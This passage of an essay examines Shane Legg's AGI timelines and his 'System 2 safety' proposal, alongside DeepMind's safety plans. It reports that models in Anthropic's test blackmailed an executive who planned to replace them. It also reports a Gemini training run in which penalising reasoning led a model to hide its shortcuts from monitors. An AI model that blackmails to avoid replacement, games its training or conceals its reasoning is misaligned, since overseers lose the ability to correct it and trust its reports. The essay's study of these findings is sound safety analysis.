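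In the comments on the 2009 post, Carl Shulman argued that to be so confident, Legg needed to explain why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and AI, and that the ones he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He admitted that this sample was probably biased. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both fields who disagreed strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right," and added that he didn't expect cognitive science to help much. This doesn't really meet the objection, because Tenenbaum's disagreement was evidence about the date whether or not his methods would lead to AGI.

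Hassabis used to be the more cautious of the two founders. In March 2022 he said he wouldn't be surprised to see AGI "in the next decade or two". In 2026 he shortened his forecast quickly. 澎湃新闻 reports that in April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, in June that it was three to five years away, and in October that it was two to three. The October forecast puts AGI between late 2028 and late 2029.

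Hassabis's forecast is earlier than Legg's dates for a comparable machine. Hassabis uses DeepMind's stricter definition of AGI and, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. His standard is close to full AGI, which Legg estimated in December 2025 would arrive between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Legg may since have shortened his estimate of the gap between minimal and full AGI. He told Fry that when people's timelines differ, he often finds they are using different definitions, and that he sometimes agrees with what they expect to happen. Here the different definitions hide a disagreement, because Hassabis's dates are later than Legg's for minimal AGI but earlier than Legg's for full AGI.

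Legg and Hassabis also seem to weigh the evidence differently. 澎湃新闻 cites progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company Hassabis runs, as one basis for his new forecast. Isomorphic builds on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, but Legg told Patel that he did not think projects like AlphaFold were likely to be on the path to AGI.

Both founders have an obvious motive to say that AGI is near, and for years that was a good reason to discount such forecasts. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI forecasting, suggests in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the discount should be modest. He compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still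 underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to eighteen months. It would be rash to apply that rule to Legg's longer forecast, and Todd's evidence is largely about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, none of which is minimal AGI. Forecasters who expected little effect on GDP and employment by now were right. Still, expert opinion has been a poor reason to think Legg's forecast is too early.

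### Credit for consistency

Patel read Legg the 2011 forecast and asked how he had made such an accurate estimate so early. The forecast can't be called accurate yet, because the event it predicts hasn't happened. But Legg deserves credit for publishing a distribution when most of his field thought the subject was absurd, and for keeping it largely unchanged through years of hype and disappointment. His consistency is weaker evidence of good forecasting than it seems, because a stubborn forecaster would also keep the same date. The table also shows that his confidence has changed since 2023.

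A 50% forecast is also very hard to get wrong. Legg joked to Patel that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong, and that he would reply, "Come on, I said 50% chance." The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. At 65%, Legg scores 0.12 if minimal AGI arrives before 2028 and 0.42 if it doesn't. The new forecast is more informative than the old one because he would score clearly worse if it turned out wrong.

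Someone still has to decide whether the forecast came true. Legg's proposed test, months of searching for ordinary tasks the machine can't do, would settle the matter if a developer and its critics agreed to run it before the deadline. Without that, Legg could declare success on 1 January 2028 while sceptics denied it, much as he predicted in 2009. He would also be judging a forecast about his own industry. Unlike the 2009 date, the 65% figure came from a senior Google executive, and he gave no reasons for it in his reply. It will need better support than the age of the original forecast.

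## Safety and preparation for AGI

If minimal AGI arrives by 2028, developers have little time to make it safe. Legg was worried about AGI safety before he co-founded DeepMind. Only about a tenth of his posts concern safety, so most of the detail in this section comes from his interviews, a short talk and papers he co-wrote.

### How dangerous Legg thinks AGI is

In his 2011 questionnaire, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He was also asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. His answer assumes that developers do the job badly, so it isn't an estimate of the overall chance that AI kills everyone, which would also account for the chance that they do it well.

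He came closer to estimating that chance in 2023, when he told TIME that he and others had a 70% chance of solving the alignment problem by 2028. This is the problem of making powerful AI systems behave as their creators intend. "It may not be as hard as we think," he said. That year he also gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. If the two events were independent, the chance of having AGI by then without a solution would be 15%. They probably aren't, since Legg thinks a safe system needs many of the same abilities that make a system an AGI.

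Legg also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as did Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) dates the statement to 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability and proposes no policy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. Legg's signature is good evidence that he took the risk of extinction seriously, but not of how likely he thought extinction was.

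His concern goes well beyond minimal AGI. On Google DeepMind's podcast he said that the brain runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at about 30 metres per second, while a data centre can use 200 megawatts and send signals at the speed of light. Each is a ten-million-fold difference, and he concluded that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit. The comparison makes superintelligence plausible, but it doesn't show how much intelligence the extra power and speed would add. Legg himself said in 2011 that even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less from more computing power.

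### System 2 safety

Legg told Patel that trying to contain or limit a very capable system is "probably not a winning strategy". The system itself has to be ethical, and he proposed getting there by copying what a conscientious person does with a hard decision. He calls this System 2 safety, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). It works like this:

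1. The system works out which actions are open to it.
2. It uses its model of the world to predict what each action would lead to.
3. It judges the actions and their consequences by ethical principles that people have given it.
4. It takes the most ethical action.
5. People check the reasoning, both before release and while the system is in use.

On the podcast, Legg used lying as an example. A rule against lying is usually right, but if dangerous people are looking for someone, a lie might save that person's life. A system that only follows the rule would get this case wrong, while one that reasons about the consequences could get it right.

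The usual alternative is to train better instincts into the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. Legg told Patel that this helps but is unlikely to be robust, because it corrects the model's behaviour in many separate situations out of an enormous number of possible ones. He compared it to training yourself out of a bad habit.

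He made the case more formally that December in a talk, *System Two Safety* (Legg, 2023). He defined a safe AGI as one at least as ethical as a competent, highly ethical person, and argued that any such system needs a good model of the world, robust reasoning and a clear specification of the values it should follow. He thought fairly normal human values wouldn't be too hard to specify, because a model trained on human writing already contains them and developers only have to point to them. He suggested that, given all three, a program could run the model through the steps above each time it had to act, and he asked the audience to tell him what was wrong with the idea.

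Patel pointed out that a model that has read Mao also understands Maoist ethics, and asked how developers could make sure it follows the ethics they chose. Legg first answered that they should tell the system which principles to follow. When Patel asked how anyone would make sure it did, Legg said that people would have to check. He also argued that a system that consistently acted on good values wouldn't do anything to undermine them. Even if that is right, it doesn't explain how the system would acquire those values, which Legg conceded was "the challenge".

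### Three premises

System 2 safety depends on the system understanding ethics well, applying that understanding when it acts, and writing down reasoning that reflects what drives its actions. Research published since Legg's talk supports the first assumption better than the other two.

Legg wanted the system to understand human ethics at least as well as a very good ethicist. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The raters slightly preferred GPT-4o's advice. But Legg also wanted the understanding to be robust. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that most of the models they tested tended to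 answer "no", so rewording a dilemma could reverse the advice. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may well be more consistent. Legg's proposal to question a system at length about ethics before trusting it would be a reasonable way to find out.

A model can recognize that an action is wrong and still take it. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Some models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then did it anyway.

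Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. Legg could also reply that nobody had set these models up to choose the most ethical action. They weighed ethics against other goals and chose the other goals. That is a fair reply, but it means that step-by-step reasoning is not enough unless the ethical judgement decides the action. The experiment also offers some support for Legg's last step, because anyone reading the reasoning could have stopped the email.

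That only works if the reasoning is "an accurate reflection of what it's really trying to do", which Legg said on the podcast that people must check. He is also one of the many co-authors of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which calls reading a model's reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. The opportunity is fragile partly because training can change what a model writes without changing what it does.

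Google later saw this happen in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or no longer mentioning them. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

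This finding limits how Legg's checkers can respond to a bad plan. They can block the action or withdraw the model, but punishing the model for writing the plan down may teach it to leave the next one out. The finding fits what Legg had told Patel, that reinforcement has "some dangerous aspects" and that he preferred to check the reasoning process. But it also leaves his proposal with no obvious way to correct a system that honestly writes down bad reasoning.

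### The wider safety plan

Legg is also a co-author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long Google DeepMind paper on preventing harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. It divides the risks into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a person deliberately uses the system to do harm.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system does harm without realising that it will.
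- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It recommends countering misuse by finding out which dangerous abilities a model has, then restricting who can use them and securing the model against theft. It proposes two defences against misalignment. Developers should first try to build a model with the right aims, using better oversight and training. They should also monitor the model and limit its access, so that it can do less damage if the first defence fails.

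The second line of defence is in tension with Legg's remark that containment is probably not a winning strategy, though the two are compatible if containment only has to work for a while, on systems that people can still supervise. The second and third premises have fared poorly, so it is good that the company has adopted this defence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists "AI Control", including monitoring and prevention, among its safeguards.

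### The economy after AGI

By December 2025 Legg's main interest had moved to what happens if AGI arrives and is reasonably safe. He said on the podcast that the system in which people exchange labour for access to resources "may not work the same anymore". That winter he advertised on X for an economist to study what might replace it.

As a rule of thumb, Legg expects advanced AI to be able to do at least part of any job that a person can do entirely on an ordinary laptop. That includes much of the best-paid work, such as corporate law, finance and software engineering. He suggested that a team of 100 software engineers might shrink to 20 within a few years. Plumbers are safer for now, because robots first have to become capable of the work and then cheap enough to use. People whose audiences value them as particular people, such as influencers, may also keep their work.

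Legg expects the economy to produce much more, so the difficulty is how to distribute it, and he offered no scheme for doing so. Greater output doesn't by itself give anything to the 80 engineers who lost their jobs, and they may also have less bargaining power because employers no longer need them. Legg told the heads of the Russell Group, an association of leading British universities, that every department should work out what AGI means for its subject. He thinks experts often underestimate AI because they like to feel their own field is special, and that many have judged it on models a year out of date.

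His list of neglected questions also includes whether a future AGI would be conscious. Google DeepMind has a group studying this. When Legg described a humanoid robot that remembered its own history and talked about its own consciousness, leading researchers leaned one way or the other on whether it was conscious but weren't sure. He doesn't think present systems are conscious, and he is certain only that people will disagree about future ones.

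### The DeepMind Institute

The DeepMind Institute, which opened on 16 September 2026, gives Legg a place to publish work on these questions. He is its managing editor and one of its three directors, with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) reports that the institute aims to make academic research accessible to the public and will include outside researchers.

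The DeepMind Institute opened with an introduction by the directors and four other essays. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assess eleven policies for managing economic disruption. Stephen Cave argues for a cautious utopianism informed by the lessons of the twentieth century. In an essay that first appeared on X, Hassabis proposes a way to test the most advanced models. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for keeping AI reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for scheming and deception.

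According to a disclaimer on the site, readers shouldn't take the essays as Google's official view. This leaves the authors freer to disagree with the company, and the directors write in their introduction that they expect disagreement. But it also means Shah and Dragan's essay doesn't commit Google to keeping its models' reasoning readable, even though Dragan also co-wrote the company's account of Gemini 4 Argon. All three directors hold senior posts at Google or Google DeepMind. An essay arguing that the company should stop building AGI would be a good test of how much disagreement they will publish.

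### Whether to slow down

Four days before the launch, Amodei had urged AI companies to slow, but not pause, the release of their most advanced models. According to Constantin, Legg told the Financial Times that the idea was "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", and that capabilities must not outrun safety controls. His response was cautious compared with others that week. 凤凰网科技's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage, says that Altman and Elon Musk both backed Amodei's essay.

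Legg's phrase "worth considering" is not a commitment. He was similarly hesitant in 2023, when he told Patel that it was sensible to set safety tests in advance and have developers slow down if they failed them, but that concrete tests were hard to write. Google has since made progress on writing such tests. Its Gemini 4 Argon report assesses the model under a Frontier Safety Framework, with separate evaluations for areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Legg said on the podcast that a bad result could mean not releasing a model. Withholding one model is a narrower step than the industry-wide slowdown Amodei was asking for.

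In 2011 Legg thought too few people were aware of the risks from AI, but he feared that wider awareness could start an arms race if companies or governments began to panic in secret. In 2025 he cited global competition, in which his own company takes part, as a reason why it might be impossible to stop the development of superintelligence.

### Building what he warns about

The main criticism of Legg is that he warns of a technology his own laboratory is racing to build. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, told TIME in 2023 that the risks Legg acknowledges justify halting development.

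Some of the company's safety researchers have since left with similar worries. Bilal Chughtai, who worked on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, announced his resignation on 14 September 2026. According to 凤凰网科技, he wrote that he sincerely believed AI could kill everyone and was very worried about its current course. In *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that a colleague, Josh Engels, also resigned and warned that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years. Chughtai still thinks safe development is possible and has joined BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches people about AI safety. He therefore shares some of Legg's optimism about safety but is less content with how fast companies are moving.

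Patel asked Legg whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities. Legg said it was hard to judge. He said DeepMind was the first AGI company and had always had an AGI safety group, which he hoped had given the subject some credibility. Recruiting for the group had been difficult, and its first hire, in about 2013, agreed to work on safety only part-time because he feared it would damage his career. Legg also said, "I think we have accelerated capabilities", but thought that much of the progress would have happened soon anyway, because several groups often reach the same idea at once.

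Legg's answer is candid, but his argument about timing applies to safety too. If other people would soon have made DeepMind's technical discoveries, others might also have founded safety groups once AGI looked close. Legg can't use this argument to discount the company's effect on capabilities and still count its effect on safety in full. Every large laboratory can also say that its rivals would have made the same advances anyway, and if they all act on that argument, they will all develop AI faster.

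System 2 safety itself gives him a better defence. If a safe AGI must understand the world and reason well, some work on capabilities is also work on safety, and nobody could have completed the safety work first. In 2011 he similarly doubted that anyone could make a machine safe without knowing how it would work. This argument justifies building capable systems to study them, but not building them quickly. A slower pace would give researchers more time to find out whether they can trust a model's written reasoning.
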